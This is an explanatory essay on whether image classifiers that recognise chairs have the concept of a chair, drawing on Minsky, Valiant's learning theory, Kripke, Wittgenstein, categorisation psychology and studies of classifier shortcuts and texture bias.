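# Does a neural network that recognises chairs have the concept of a chair?

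## Recognising a chair and saying what a chair is

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and assigns it one of a set of labels, such as "chair" or "lamp". Its builders today collect many photographs that other people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels mostly agree with theirs, without anyone writing down what a chair is. The program can then pick out chairs in photographs it was not trained on. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that such a program has the concept of a chair, or even that what it computes is the concept. Others reply that it only labels individual cases as chairs or not. They disagree partly about machines and partly about what a concept is.

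In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the chair to show how little the artificial intelligence of his day could do. He wrote that there was "no AI vision program which can find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images", and that the concept of a chair was hard to characterise simply. He objected that researchers reduced the scene to a few symbols themselves, which left the program little to do but search. Brooks thought a truly intelligent program would start from the photograph. Cameron Buckner begins *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) with this passage and then describes the progress since. Chairs became a routine test category, for instance in the Pascal Visual Object Classes challenge of 2012, a standard photograph-labelling contest in which deep neural networks held the best scores when Buckner wrote.

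Engineers solved the problem of finding chairs without first giving an account of what a chair is, and their solution did not produce such an account.

### From pixels to a verdict

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A small picture, 224 pixels on a side, contains 150,528 numbers. A classifier multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products to produce a score for each label. If there are many labels, the program picks the one with the highest score. If the only choice is chair or not, it compares a single score with a threshold. The classifier's decision function maps every possible input to a label, including grids of numbers that no camera would ever produce.

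Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a version small enough to work by hand in *19.6 Recognizers*, a page of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Suppose that some earlier stage has already established which parts of a chair are in sight: four legs, a seat and a back, six features in all. A rule that demanded all six would miss most chairs, since at least one leg is usually out of view and anyone sitting in the chair hides the seat. So Minsky's recogniser gives the verdict "chair" when at least five of the six are in sight. Let each x be 1 if its feature is in sight and 0 if it is not. The verdict is "chair" when

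x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ ≥ 5

Six features, each present or absent, make 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The rule's entire decision function is to accept 7 of them, the one with all six features and the six with exactly five, and to reject the other 57.

The recogniser makes mistakes, as Minsky says. It misses a chair half hidden behind a desk. It accepts a seat with all four legs on the same side, because it detects which parts are present but not how they are arranged. One of the seven combinations it accepts is a seat and four legs with no back, so it can mistake a table for a chair if it takes the tabletop for a seat.

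Minsky considers repairs in *19.7 Weighing Evidence*. One is to give some evidence more weight. Suppose the back has a weight of 2, the other features stay at 1 and the threshold rises to 6. The table then scores 5 and fails, while a chair with one leg out of view still scores 6 and passes. However, a chair with its back out of the frame also fails. Alternatively, someone who already has a table recogniser can add its output to the sum with a negative weight, as evidence against a chair.

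Choosing weights by hand is tedious even with six features, and impractical with 150,000 inputs. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which Minsky dates to 1959, had a procedure for learning them from a teacher who pointed out its errors. In its simplest form, the procedure lowers the weight of every feature present when the machine labels a table "chair", and raises the weight of every feature present when it misses a chair. If the answer is right, the weights stay the same.

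Modern networks are trained in much the same way, but with more precise calculations. The weights start out random. The program computes scores for some labelled photographs and measures how far the scores are from the right answers. It then calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, adjusts every weight slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next photographs. At the end, the builders test the program on photographs not used in training.

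In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there are limits to what machines like the Perceptron can do by adding up evidence. For example, a pen might be able to trace one line drawing in a single stroke but need two separate strokes for another. If both drawings are cut into tiny pieces, and the two sets of pieces have the same corners, line endings and total length of line, no choice of weights on the pieces can tell the drawings apart, because the relations between the pieces are lost. The seat with its legs all on one side presents the same problem.

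A deep network also weighs evidence, but in layers. Units in the first layer weigh small patches of pixels, units in the next layer weigh the outputs of the first, and so on up to the final scores. Between layers, the program also applies a step that is not simple addition, such as turning every negative sum into zero. This step lets a later unit respond to an arrangement of parts, such as a leg under the corner of a seat, and not only to the parts themselves. In principle, the argument about the heaps therefore doesn't apply to a deep network.

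Minsky chose legs, seat and back as the features in his rule, which anyone can read. A deep network has millions of weights, all set by the training procedure, and nobody chose or named its features. Some may correspond to chair legs, while others may correspond to nothing that English has a word for.

### Why chairs resist definition

Traditionally, saying what a chair is means defining it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, analysing a concept on the classical theory means giving conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for being in its extension, the set of things the concept applies to. The extension of the concept of a chair is the set of all chairs. A condition is necessary if everything in the extension meets it, and conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets them all is in the extension.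 The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man.

Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), explain why the view that concepts are definitions was attractive for so long. A single set of conditions would account for how people learn a concept (they put the conditions together), how they apply it (they check each one) and what it refers to (whatever in fact meets them). But philosophers have found few definitions that work. They used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963. Despite dozens of papers since, they still haven't agreed on a replacement.

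Chairs are also hard to define. In *12.5 The Function of Structures*, Minsky considers two definitions. "A thing with legs and a back and seat" excludes the many chairs that do not divide into those parts, such as a moulded shell on a pedestal. "Something you can sit upon" includes walls and horses. He argues in *12.13 Bridge-Definitions* that descriptions of structure are usually too tight and descriptions of purpose usually too loose, so a definition has to combine the two. For a chair, this means explaining how its parts meet the needs of a human body that is sitting down. Someone who knows this can see that a box will serve as a chair if it is the right height and the sitter can manage without a backrest or room to bend the knees. A list of parts would not allow them to see this. Minsky did not think such knowledge could always be put into words. He held that meanings are connections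 across a large and changing network in the mind, and that explanations in words are partial hints.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a more radical doubt in 1953, that the things a word covers might not need to have anything in common. His best-known example was games, which he said were connected by family resemblance. Minsky was not convinced. In *12.12 Meaning and Definition* he argued that games seem unrelated only when one compares their physical form, and that they look much more alike when seen as engaging, diverting activities deliberately detached from real life. But in the next section he granted that "diverting activity" is too broad, so he had identified something games share but not what distinguishes them from other activities.

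In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They describe it as a set of items AB, BC, CD, DE, in which neighbours share a letter but no letter appears in all of them. They had 400 psychology students list the attributes of objects from six broad categories, with twenty objects in each. In two of the categories, no attribute applied to all twenty objects, and in the other four only one did. The objects that shared the most attributes with the rest were also the ones that people rated as the best examples. For furniture, where "chair" headed the list, the rank correlation was 0.88. The five most typical pieces of furniture had 13 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. Rosch and Mervis suspected that people feel so sure a definition must exist because they think of the good examples, which do have a lot in common.

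This result only partly applies to chairs, because furniture is a broader category than chair. Chair belongs to what Rosch and Mervis call the basic level, the level at which people usually name things, and there they found many more attributes common to all members. Across fifteen pictures of chairs, from the best example to the worst, typicality again rose with the number of shared attributes (a correlation of 0.81). However, the two judges who chose the pictures had kept to objects that were clearly chairs, so the result does not show where the category ends. Even attributes shared by all chairs would not define a chair unless they also excluded stools and sofas.

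According to prototype theory, which grew out of this work, something falls under a concept if it has enough of a certain set of properties, and no single property is necessary. Minsky's five-of-six rule is a simple rule of this kind, and it is exact, because having at least five of the six features is both necessary and sufficient for his recogniser to give a positive verdict. So the failure of short definitions does not rule out an exact rule, though a definition may have to do more than be exact.

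Prototypes best explain quick judgments, but people don't always classify things by appearance. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, will still call it a dog. Some concepts also don't seem to have a prototype. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday, which nobody could identify from a photograph.

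The extension may not have a sharp boundary either. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg had thirty students judge whether an item belonged to a category for 540 such pairs, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and many of them changed their own answers between sessions on items of that sort, so there may be no agreed human answer about bookends for a program to match.

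Even when a concept has a sharp boundary, knowing its extension (the set of things it applies to) is different from having a definition. "The only even prime" and "the sum of one and one" pick out the same number but describe it differently. A complete catalogue of the world's chairs would give the extension, but it would not include a statement of what makes any of them a chair. Training a classifier is aimed at the extension, because the labels it learns from and the labels it produces are both judgments about particular cases.

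### Four claims

Someone impressed by a good chair classifier might say any of the following:

1. The network sorts pictures as people do.
2. Its decision function is the concept of a chair.
3. The network has the concept of a chair.
4. The network tells us what the concept of a chair is.

Each step down this list needs its own argument, and a sensible person could stop at any of them. People can easily go from the top to the bottom without noticing the steps.

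If Minsky's recogniser were used in a warehouse that held only ordinary chairs and floor lamps, all in plain view, it would sort them exactly as the staff do. But its decision function also accepts four legs and a seat with no back, so it would classify a table as a chair if one arrived. The machine and the staff agree about the objects in the warehouse, but the function covers all 64 combinations. One can therefore accept that the machine sorts these objects as people do and deny that its function is the concept of a chair.

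On one view, a concept is simply a function from cases to verdicts, which is how learning theorists in the tradition of Leslie Valiant use the word. A function is an abstract object, like a number, and something can contain a description of the function without having the concept. A postcard printed with the right table of cases and verdicts, for example, has no concepts. Philosophers who take concepts to be abstract objects already distinguish between a concept and having it. Christopher Peacocke, who thinks of concepts as closer to meanings than to functions, allows that there are concepts nobody will ever acquire. Other philosophers take a concept to be an ability. On that view, having the concept of a cat might require both telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about cats. A chair classifier tells chairs from other things but doesn't infer that somebody could sit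 on them.

Most people would say that a four-year-old has the concept of a chair if she fetches one when asked, climbs onto it and complains that it wobbles. Yet if asked what a chair is, she may answer that you sit on it, which is also true of the floor. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) reports Wittgenstein's suggestion that having a concept need not consist in knowing a definition and may consist in appreciating the concept's role in thought and practice. Someone who agrees can accept that a network has the concept of a chair and still expect to learn nothing from it about what a chair is.

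A system can also contain a definition of a chair without having the concept. A dictionary contains a rough definition, but it has no concepts. The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations. Someone who holds this view could say that the network has the concept, in some pattern of its internal activity, while denying that the decision function is the concept. Buckner, who argues that deep networks carry out a real form of abstraction, is more cautious. He sets aside whether they implement concepts in the sense that goes back to Gottlob Frege, which requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness, and discusses only what he calls subjective category representations.

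## The concept as a function from cases to verdicts

In learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn from examples, a "concept" is a function from cases to verdicts. This usage comes mainly from Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which introduced the framework that much of the field still uses.

Valiant counted a program as learned if the learner had acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. Recognising a table was one of his examples, because people learn to do it but find it hard to say what procedure they follow. He dealt only with skills that consist of telling whether something is true of a given case. A learner has learned a concept, in his sense, once it has deduced a program for recognising that concept.

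Valiant represented the concept itself as a Boolean function, which takes a list of yes/no facts and returns yes or no. Minsky's chair recogniser, which gives the verdict "chair" when at least five of six parts are in sight, computes such a function. Valiant also allowed for facts that the learner doesn't know. The concept then applies only if the function would return yes whatever the unknown facts turned out to be. If Minsky's recogniser has found five parts, it can give the verdict "chair" without checking for the sixth. If it has found four and has not yet looked for the others, the concept does not yet apply.

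### Robots and elephants

This definition is attractive because it explains how a concept could pass from one mind to another without anybody defining it. Valiant imagined a world of robots and elephants in which one robot has worked out how to recognise an elephant. Suppose its procedure is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition is met when at least one of a few given facts is true. Valiant proved that the robot can teach this procedure to all the others by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. It doesn't have to transmit the procedure itself or point out things that are not elephants.

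Minsky's chair rule has the right form, so it can show how the lesson works. The rule requires at least five of six parts to be in sight, which is the same as requiring that no two are missing. It is therefore equivalent to 15 conditions, one for each pair of parts, each requiring at least one of the pair to be in sight.

The pupil doesn't know this. It begins with every condition that mentions one or two of the parts, such as "the seat is in sight" or "the back is in sight or the seat is not". There are 72 of these, not counting those that are true of everything. Together they contradict one another, so at first the pupil accepts nothing. When the teacher says "chair" of a chair in full view, the pupil crosses out the 21 conditions that this chair doesn't meet. The remaining 51 together require all six parts to be in sight. When the teacher says "chair" of one whose back is hidden, the pupil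 crosses out "the back is in sight" and a few others, and its rule becomes slightly more lenient. After six such chairs, each with a different part hidden, only the 15 correct conditions are left. At every stage the pupil's rule is either right or too strict, so it never accepts anything that the teacher would reject.

Suppose the pupil learns in a room where the back of every chair is always in view and there are no tables. It never strikes out "the back is in sight", so its function differs from the teacher's on exactly one of the 64 combinations, a seat and four legs with no back. That combination never occurs in the room, so the two robots agree about everything they see.

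Valiant required only that the teacher and the learner agree on an overwhelming fraction of the natural inputs, the ones that occur where the concept is learned and used. He wrote that what their programs do with other inputs has no relevance. In his closing remarks, he concluded that a learnable concept is "nothing more than a short program that distinguishes some natural inputs from some others", and added that thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities". If he is right, misclassifying some bizarre imaginary chair is not a fault in a chair classifier.

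### How many examples it takes

Textbooks now define learning a little differently. They assume some probability distribution over cases, which represents how often each kind of case turns up. The error of a function is the probability that it disagrees with the target concept, the correct labelling, on a case drawn at random. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a function whose error is at most ε. The ε allows for rare cases that the learner has never met. The δ allows for the chance that the learner draws an unrepresentative sample and is misled by it. Valiant used a single parameter for both, and for the classes of concept he studied he allowed no false positives.

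This definition makes it possible to calculate how many examples are enough. Let H be a finite set of candidate functions that contains the target, and write |H| for the number of functions in it. Lecture notes from Princeton University state the theorem that a learner succeeds if it finds a function in H that fits all m of its examples, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give a short proof. A function is bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad function agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on all of m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

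Take cases described by 20 yes/no features, and let ε and δ both be 0.05. Suppose first that the learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules such as "has a seat and has a back and does not have a door". Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The bound is then about 500 examples, even though 20 features make 1,048,576 possible inputs.

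Suppose instead that the learner considers every possible function. Each of the 1,048,576 inputs can then get either verdict, so H has 2 to the power 1,048,576 members, and the bound rises to about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of different inputs. Fewer examples may be enough, but the learner still needs millions. For any input it has not seen, exactly half of the functions that fit its examples give the verdict yes and half give no, so it can only guess. If all inputs are equally common and the target could be any function, the learner needs about 2.4 million random examples to see 90% of the inputs and bring its expected error down to 5%.

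So examples alone don't teach a concept. A learner can generalise from a few hundred cases only because it ruled out almost every function before seeing any cases. But the target may be among the functions it ruled out. For example, no conjunction accepts exactly the seven combinations that Minsky's rule accepts, so a learner limited to conjunctions would eventually find that no function in H fits the cases it has seen.

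Having enough examples also does not guarantee that a learner can find the function in a reasonable time. Valiant gave the example of a good cipher, which is easy to compute with the key but infeasible to work out from examples of its output, even examples the learner chooses. If such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Valiant suspected that only a quite narrow class of functions was learnable, and that a teacher would have to build complicated concepts out of simpler ones, much as a programmer does.

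The bound reveals little about the networks that now recognise chairs. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania interpret ln|H| as roughly the number of bits needed to describe one function in H. A network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, takes 32 million bits if each weight is a 32-bit number. With ε and δ at 0.05, the bound would require over 440 million examples. Networks learn from far fewer. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that the standard theorems give no guarantee for networks, because networks can represent so many functions. They can even fit random labels. He nevertheless thinks their practical record shows that they often come close to the best possible predictor. If so, something in their architecture and training must favour some functions over others, but the theorem doesn't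 identify it.

### Could the network be wrong?

Suppose a network labels a garden table "chair". Its builders would count this as an error, and they routinely measure such errors. But if the network's decision function were the concept of a chair, the table would fall under the concept and the label would be correct, as would any other label the network gave.

Learning theory has an answer to this, because it distinguishes the target concept from what the learner produces. In Valiant's definition, the target is a program f, the learner's attempt at it is a program g, and an error is a case on which they differ. On this account, the concept of a chair is still a function, and the network's decision function approximates it, possibly very well, without being the concept itself.

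A defender then has to say which function is the target. In the story of the elephants, it is the first robot's program. But the same problem then arises for the teacher. If Minsky's recogniser is the teacher, it will classify a table as a chair, and the pupil from the room without tables will reject the same table. By the theory's standard the pupil is wrong, but most people would say that the teacher made the mistake.

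Human teachers make mistakes too, so the target cannot simply be the function that matches everything they would say. Saul Kripke developed this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using addition as his example. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and all their past answers fit addition. Those answers also fit a function Kripke called "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant addition rather than quus.

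One might reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke objected that people have dispositions for only finitely many sums, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. He added that some people are disposed to get sums wrong, perhaps because they forget to carry. If these people mean whichever function matches their dispositions, then they never make a mistake, and they don't mean addition. But meaning addition is supposed to settle what answer someone should give, even when they are disposed to give a different one.

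A learning theorist might say that quus was never in H. That would explain why a learner arrives at addition, but it would not show what makes addition the correct target.

The usual defence of a dispositional account is to idealise the dispositions. The target for "chair" is then what people would say in good light, with time to walk round the object and sit on it. Kripke thought it would be hard to specify these good conditions without covertly defining them as the ones in which people answer correctly. For addition, the idealisation must also be extreme, because it has to cover numbers too large for any brain to hold.

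The idealisation is much more modest for chairs. Someone who mistakes a tabletop for a seat in a photograph will usually change their mind when they see the table itself, and one doesn't need a definition of a chair to know that a close look is better than a glance. It is also hard to imagine what could make everybody's considered verdict about an ordinary chair wrong, whereas people who called whales fish could have looked as closely as they liked and still been wrong. It is therefore more plausible that people's considered verdicts fix the target concept as a function for chairs than for things with a hidden nature, though Kripke's question about what people should say remains open even for chairs.

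### Hearts and kidneys

Two different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. The standard example, from W. V. Quine, is the pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Suppose that every creature with one has the other. Then the two concepts have the same extension, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys.

Valiant's method of learning cannot distinguish the concept of a creature with a heart from that of a creature with kidneys. If the teacher picks out creatures with hearts as positive examples, every example also has kidneys, so the learner has no reason to drop either condition. The learner ends up with "has a heart and has kidneys", whichever of the two the teacher had in mind.

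A defender can reply that a function covers every combination of facts, not only the ones that occur. One such combination is a creature with a heart and no kidneys, for which the two functions give different verdicts. This distinguishes the two concepts, but it relies on a verdict about an unnatural input. Valiant said such inputs were irrelevant, and a defender who uses this reply can't also dismiss them.

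A case from medicine supports the reply against Valiant. Surgeons sometimes remove both of a patient's kidneys, and dialysis keeps the patient alive. Nobody had to revise their concepts to recognise such a patient as a creature with a heart and no kidneys, because those concepts already covered such cases before any occurred.

Even a function that covers every possible case won't separate all concepts. A closed figure with three straight sides must have three angles, and vice versa, so no possible figure fits one description but not the other. If concepts are functions, the two descriptions express the same concept, although a child might grasp one and still have to learn that the other applies.

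The defender could identify concepts with programs instead of functions, but this would divide concepts too finely. Valiant did describe a concept as a short program in his closing remarks, and a program that counts sides is different from one that counts angles. But Minsky's rule, which adds up six numbers and compares the total with 5, is also a different program from the list of 15 pairs, although both give the same verdicts. If the concept is the program, a person who counts parts and a person who checks pairs have different concepts of a chair, even though they could never disagree about whether something is a chair.

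Philosophers traditionally say that concepts with the same extension can differ in the properties they pick things out by. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", for example, are assumed to apply to the same animals but pick them out by different organs. As Freiesleben notes, though, specifying a concept by such properties requires further, more basic concepts. In this example, the theory must also explain the difference between a heart and a kidney. Valiant could take facts about such properties as given because his learner receives a list of them. A network that receives pixels has no such list, so its decision function does not show which properties it picks chairs out by.

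### The chair that disappears

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines going to fetch a chair that suddenly vanishes. One might say it must have been an illusion, but a little later the chair is back, and people can touch it. Then it seems to disappear again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for deciding if the word "chair" covers this sort of thing. We don't, but he thought we didn't miss them, and he saw no reason to conclude that the word has no meaning.

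Friedrich Waismann, who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, named the phenomenon open texture in his paper *Verifiability* (1945). One of his examples was a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. Adding rules about a vague word's borderline can make it more precise, but no set of rules will anticipate every situation in which a doubt could arise. Waismann thought nearly all concepts of everyday things had open texture.

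A decision function has no such gaps, because it assigns a label to every input, even a photograph of a disappearing chair. If people have no verdict on some cases, then the function contains verdicts that the concept does not.

The function could return a third value, as Valiant's programs do when they return "undetermined". But they do so when facts are missing, and Wittgenstein's puzzle remains even when all the facts are known. A builder could also make the classifier give no verdict when its score is close to the threshold. This would deal with some borderline cases, but a strange input may score far from the threshold.

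Valiant's remark about natural inputs is a better reply. Disappearing chairs don't occur, so the function's verdict on them is a by-product of the program and not part of the concept. A similar point applies in statistics. Training a classifier aims to approximate the best possible predictor, which gives each input its most probable label if all mistakes are equally bad. Freiesleben points out that this predictor's values are fixed only where the data have a positive probability of occurring, and that it could take any value elsewhere and still be the best. Some adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, lie in these regions.

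This reply works, but it changes the claim. If the verdicts on unnatural inputs are not part of the concept, the concept is at most the part of the decision function that covers natural inputs, and many different decision functions share that part. The two robots that disagreed only about a seat with four legs and no back would have the same concept in the room where one of them learned.

What counts as a natural case also changes over time. When the first beanbag chair was made, people had to decide whether to call it a chair. A classifier trained before then would already have assigned a verdict to photographs of it, but only as a by-product of training, since there were no human judgments of beanbag chairs for the verdict to match. The verdict became right or wrong once people had made their decision.

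People's judgements about imaginary cases offer some support for Valiant's doubts about thought experiments. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) describes an earlier study of his in which people read about the offspring of two zebras that looked and behaved just like a horse because of an experimental diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. In another case, a fruit from an orange tree looked and tasted like a lemon because of its growing conditions, and again only a third called it an orange. This disagreement is a problem for philosophers' thought experiments if they depend on people reaching the same verdict.

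But people do agree about some unnatural cases, such as the dog that a surgeon has made to look like a raccoon. And some thought experiments are about ordinary situations. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief about the time, and most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. Valiant's remark gives no reason to dismiss that example. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson give verdicts about imagined scenarios a much larger role, arguing that they are how we find out what our concepts are.

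### Whose function?

The story of the elephants has a single teacher, but modern classifiers learn from labels that many people supplied. If those people disagree, there may not be one target for the classifier to approximate.

People disagree about what belongs in broad categories. The students in *Natural categories*, who were divided over bookends, changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time, according to Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*. Hampton later reanalysed 482 of the study's items and found that for 324 of them, about two thirds, between 5% and 95% of verdicts were positive.

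Carelessness alone does not explain these disagreements. A separate group of 24 students had rated how typical each item was of its category, and after a correction for differences between categories, these ratings accounted for about 86% of the variation in how likely students were to say yes. Most of the exceptions also had plausible explanations. For example, students were less willing to call a stove or a refrigerator furniture than its typicality suggested, perhaps because they thought of it as an appliance. The lists included many borderline cases, so the share of disputed items is a poor guide to how often people disagree in everyday life.

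William Labov had found something similar for cups and bowls, categories about as specific as chairs. People put the boundary between the two at different combinations of height and width, and they disagreed more about unusual shapes than typical ones.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues looked for differences that don't depend on borderline cases. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target word, either an animal such as "finch" or an American politician. Each person then answered 36 questions twice each, in the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but agreement between people averaged only 50%.

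The second figure is hard to interpret. It was as low as 33% for some words, so it cannot be simple pairwise agreement, which can't average much below half when there are only two possible answers. A more informative analysis used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers, taking into account how often they contradicted themselves. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Depending on the animal, two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group. People were mostly unaware of these differences. On most questions they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the real proportion.

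In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues had 1,000 other people answer questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

This study is weaker evidence against the functional view than it may appear, because it did not ask anyone whether something was a finch. Two people could disagree about whether finches are more like penguins or whales and still classify exactly the same birds as finches. On the functional view, they would have the same concept of a finch. The results do count against that view for someone who already thinks judgments of similarity are part of the concept.

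The borderline cases in the 1978 study are a more direct problem. Valiant expected a concept to vary as it spread through a population. If each robot misses at most 1% of the elephants its own teacher would recognise, the tenth pupil in a chain could miss almost 10% of those the first robot recognised. But he thought any consensus would be about natural inputs. Bookends are natural inputs, since people own them, yet people disagree about whether they are furniture.

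Valiant can reply that he asked for agreement on an overwhelming fraction of natural inputs, not on all of them. The fraction depends on how often each thing turns up. People see chairs all day and rarely have to classify a bookend, so they can disagree about bookends and still agree almost all the time. This reply seems right for chairs in particular. People agree about enough chairs, and enough things that aren't chairs, that it makes sense to say a classifier approximates the common concept.

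A classifier trained on many people's labels will tend towards the most common verdict on each disputed case, and the resulting set of verdicts may not match any one labeller's. Suppose one labeller counts bookends and rugs as furniture but not vases, another counts rugs and vases but not bookends, and a third counts bookends and vases but not rugs. Each item gets two votes out of three, so the majority function accepts all three items, although no labeller does.

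## Where a network's verdicts and human verdicts differ

A classifier trained on many people's labels will still disagree with nearly everyone about some pictures. One common argument treats these disagreements as evidence that it has not learned the human concept:

1. A system that had our concept of a chair would make the kinds of mistakes about chairs that we make.
2. Classifiers make other kinds of mistakes.
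3. So classifiers have learned something other than our concept.

The argument concerns the kinds of mistakes made rather than their number. Suppose a person and a classifier each mislabel 5 pictures out of 100. The person's five are all stools in bad light, while the classifier's five are clear photographs of chairs on grass. Their scores are equal, but they seem to use different cues to recognise chairs.

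A system could have our concept of a chair and still make different mistakes from ours, because mistakes depend on the senses as well as on the concept. A short-sighted person without glasses may take a heap of laundry for a chair. Someone blind from birth, who knows chairs by touch, will never be misled by a shadow. Both have the same concept of a chair as everyone else. An odd mistake is therefore evidence that a classifier lacks the concept only if it shows that the classifier relies on the wrong features, and not just that it had a poor view.

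### Snow, arms and elephant skin

Some mistakes come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with what the label means. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on one when telling wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background, and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

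Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's verdicts to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight verdicts were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the pictures influenced the verdicts, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 still trusted the classifier. Since the researchers planted this shortcut, the experiment doesn't show how common shortcuts are. But it suggests that even trained observers can't easily work out from a handful of verdicts which features a classifier uses.

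Testing a network on new photographs does not reveal that it relies on a shortcut if the shortcut works on those photographs too. In an often-told story, researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It labelled another 100 of their photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Eliezer Yudkowsky retells the story in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* but warns that it may not be true.

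A network may also rely on something that usually accompanies an object. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described a way to look for this in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. They started with random noise and gradually changed it to raise a network's score for a chosen label. Their pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network's training pictures had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the network was like the robot pupil that never saw a chair with its back hidden. The pictures suggest that an arm raised the score, but they don't show whether the network would have missed a dumbbell lying on the floor.

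In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and four neural networks on pictures of objects whose shape and texture suggested different categories. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. To make the pictures, they took 160 pictures of objects from 16 broader categories, including chairs, and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four networks labelled correctly. A program then repainted the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 categories.

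When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture of a repainted picture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks did so only 17.2% to 42.9% of the time, so they were more likely to label a cat with an elephant's texture "elephant" than "cat". Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, and a substantial share of answers matched neither shape nor texture. These percentages exclude those answers.

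The networks may not have been making mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues told participants that no answer was right or wrong, and a cat covered in elephant skin is not a photograph of either animal. The textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles, so a network that followed the texture may still have been responding to the small shapes within it. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and outlines, which do have right answers. But these pictures differ from the training photographs in many ways, so the lack of texture may not be the only reason.

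The preference for texture came at least partly from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained a new network with the same design as ResNet-50, one of the four networks, on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The new network followed the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original.

They also trained a network that could only use patches 9 pixels square, far too small to show a chair's shape. It had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When they trained and tested both networks on the repainted pictures, the small-patch network scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. So a network can label most ordinary photographs without combining parts into a shape, and ordinary training does little to make it learn to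 combine them.

All four networks date from 2012 to 2015. Changing the training pictures was enough to remove most of the preference in one of them, so the percentages may not hold for the vision systems of 2026.

### A bus on its side

People easily recognise a chair upside down on a café table. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, recognises objects in unusual positions. They used graphics software to make pictures from detailed computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. The network correctly identified 83% of the pictures that showed the objects from common views, 36 for each object. They then placed the objects at random positions and angles, and for the median object the network was right only 3.09% of the time.

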